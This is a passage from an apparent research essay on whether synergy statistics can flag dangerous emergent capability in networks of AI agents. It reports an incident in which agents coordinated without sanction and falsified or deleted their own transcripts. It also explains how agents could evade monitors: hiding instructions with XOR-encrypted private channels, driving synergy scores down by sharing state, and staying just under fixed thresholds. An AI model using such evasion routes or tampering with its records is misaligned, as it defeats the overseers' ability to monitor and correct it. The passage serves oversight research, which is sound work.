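A significance test at the 5% level gives a specificity of 95% only for networks that match the null model, and many harmless networks don't match it because they coordinate. In Riedl's guessing game, 32% of groups passed the test for emergence capacity, and none of them was dangerous. If harmless networks passed at that rate, there would be about 3,200 false alarms, as in the last row. In many of these cases, the network would have synergy but pose no danger. A larger sample would not remove these false alarms, because they come from the difference between synergy and competence rather than from sampling error.

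Requiring two tests to agree helps only if they fail on different networks. Two synergy measures calculated from the same log will often fail on the same ones, so it would be better to pair a synergy measure with a direct test of ability.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor tests a harmless network every week and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. In practice the errors would be correlated, so fewer harmless networks would trigger an alarm, but some would trigger it repeatedly.

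Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on how operators respond to each alarm. People would soon stop using the test if every alarm shut down a network. But if an alarm only leads to an evaluation of what the network can do, the test reduces the number of evaluations from 10,000 to about 500 and still catches 9 of the 10 dangerous networks, which is the best practical argument for using such statistics. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar graded response for other indicators, ranging from limits on how fast particular agents can act to a pause of all non-essential activity.

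All these figures are based on an assumed sensitivity of 90%. No one appears to know how sensitive any synergy measure is to dangerous ability, and researchers cannot estimate this without examples of networks that became dangerous.

### Partial logs and private channels

Marinazzo and colleagues needed only three spins to detect the approaching transition, whereas global transfer entropy requires all of them. This seems encouraging for a monitor with incomplete data, but every spin in the grid follows the same rule and has the same arrangement of neighbours, so any small patch represents the whole. Even in this uniform grid, the synergy peak disappeared for one pair that included a spin slightly further from the target. In a network of agents with different roles, a monitor would have to know in advance which agents to watch.

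A monitor who cannot see a private channel between agents may find no signal at all. Suppose agent A wants to send agent B a one-bit instruction. A combines the instruction with a random key by XOR, posts the result on a public board, and sends B the key privately. B recovers the instruction and follows it. A monitor who sees only the board and B's actions finds 0 bits of mutual information between the two. If the monitor also had the key, they would find 1 bit of synergy between the key and the post. Ordinary encryption would have much the same effect, so agents could avoid detection without knowing anything about synergy. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins proposes extending partial information decomposition to distinguish harmless synergy from covert collusion.

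Large records of unsanctioned coordination now exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* repeats these figures. Nobody appears to have published synergy, O-information or any of the other statistics for these records.

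TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that agents found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so a monitor might not be able to rely on them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read the material because they did not have time to read it by hand. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. A synergy analysis would carry the same risk if it needed a model to sort the messages into categories first.

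Researchers could start with a smaller public collection. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* offers about 18,000 posts by AI agents for download and invites others to analyse them. The collection excludes the agents' private reasoning, and some sites the agents used kept only edits above a minimum length of 64 or 100 characters. Short replies such as "yes" or "done" could therefore be missing, and these may be the messages that coordinate a group. An analyst could measure the effect of losing them by deleting short messages from another team's complete log and recalculating the statistics.

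### Copies, mergers and agents that adapt

Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be deleted, restarted or copied, and may create helpers. These changes can alter a synergy measure without altering what the network can do. For example, suppose ten agents each keep an independent bit, and the macro signal is the number of ones. The practical criterion, Ψ, is then 1.94 bits. If each agent gains an exact copy, the macro signal is as predictable as before, but Ψ falls to 1.18 bits because the formula now subtracts the information of 20 members instead of 10.

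Merging agents has a similar effect. If two agents each hold one input to an XOR and a developer combines them into one agent with a larger memory, their synergy becomes unique information and the measure falls to zero, although the system can still work out the answer. A monitor that follows trends would have to separate such changes from changes in what the system can do, which requires a reliable record of which agents are copies, successors or parts of others. Trends can also mislead when a network becomes less active, because each weekly log then contains fewer steps and the sampling bias makes synergy appear to rise.

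Agents may also adapt to the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Synergy measures could be very easy to evade. Ten agents whose parity persists from round to round have a Ψ of 1 bit. If every agent adds the current parity to its message, each of them predicts the next parity perfectly, and Ψ drops to 1 − 10 = −9, even though the agents coordinate exactly as before. The synergy also disappears, because any single agent now has the information.

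If a company drops every team that triggers an alarm, the remaining teams will have low scores whatever they are capable of, even if no one intended to deceive. Scores can be raised just as easily. Someone who wanted to overwhelm a monitor could have thousands of harmless agents preserve a meaningless parity.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend metrics that change over time and stay hidden from the agents, like the checks in a financial audit. A monitor could, for instance, publish its general method but keep its macro signals secret. This makes one kind of coordination harder to hide, but it does not work against a team in which every agent keeps a full copy of the team's shared state. No information in that state can then be synergistic, whichever signal the monitor picks. Sharing the full state is also a sensible way to build a reliable team, so some of the most capable networks might have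 the lowest synergy scores.

### Risk frameworks and what they would need

Risk frameworks published in 2026 use the possibility of collective ability as a reason to govern whole networks as well as single agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents could gain abilities that no member has and nobody authorised. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) takes the patchwork hypothesis as a premise for a system in which separate groups of agents set rules, carry out tasks and check the results. Ruan's working paper comes from a blockchain project and has not been peer reviewed, and it should not count as evidence for the hypothesis.

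Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who governs the agents, which also determines who could calculate a synergy measure. When one organisation runs every agent, it can keep complete logs and rerun the team to check an alarm. When several organisations share a platform under common rules, they would have to agree to pool their logs, which may contain trade secrets. In open environments, no central authority can require anyone to keep logs. A patchwork AGI that nobody planned seems most likely to arise in an open environment, where these statistics would be hardest to calculate. Reid and colleagues say that other controls depend on methods for evaluating multi-agent systems and standards for agent identity, and that both have gaps. Identity standards would especially help with copied and restarted agents.

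A framework could justify an alarm based on synergy only after a trial had tested the measure's predictions. Chu and Shen's table-and-code task would suit such a trial because no agent can solve it alone. Researchers could gradually raise the number of messages the agents may exchange until teams that used to fail begin to succeed. They would set the alarm level beforehand and record whether synergy in the agents' behaviour crossed it before success rates rose. The same trial could hide some channels, replace some members partway through and reward some teams for keeping their scores low. It should also include indicators that are easier to obtain, such as the number of messages and the results of a short direct test, since a synergy measure is worth the extra effort only if it gives an earlier or more reliable warning than they do.
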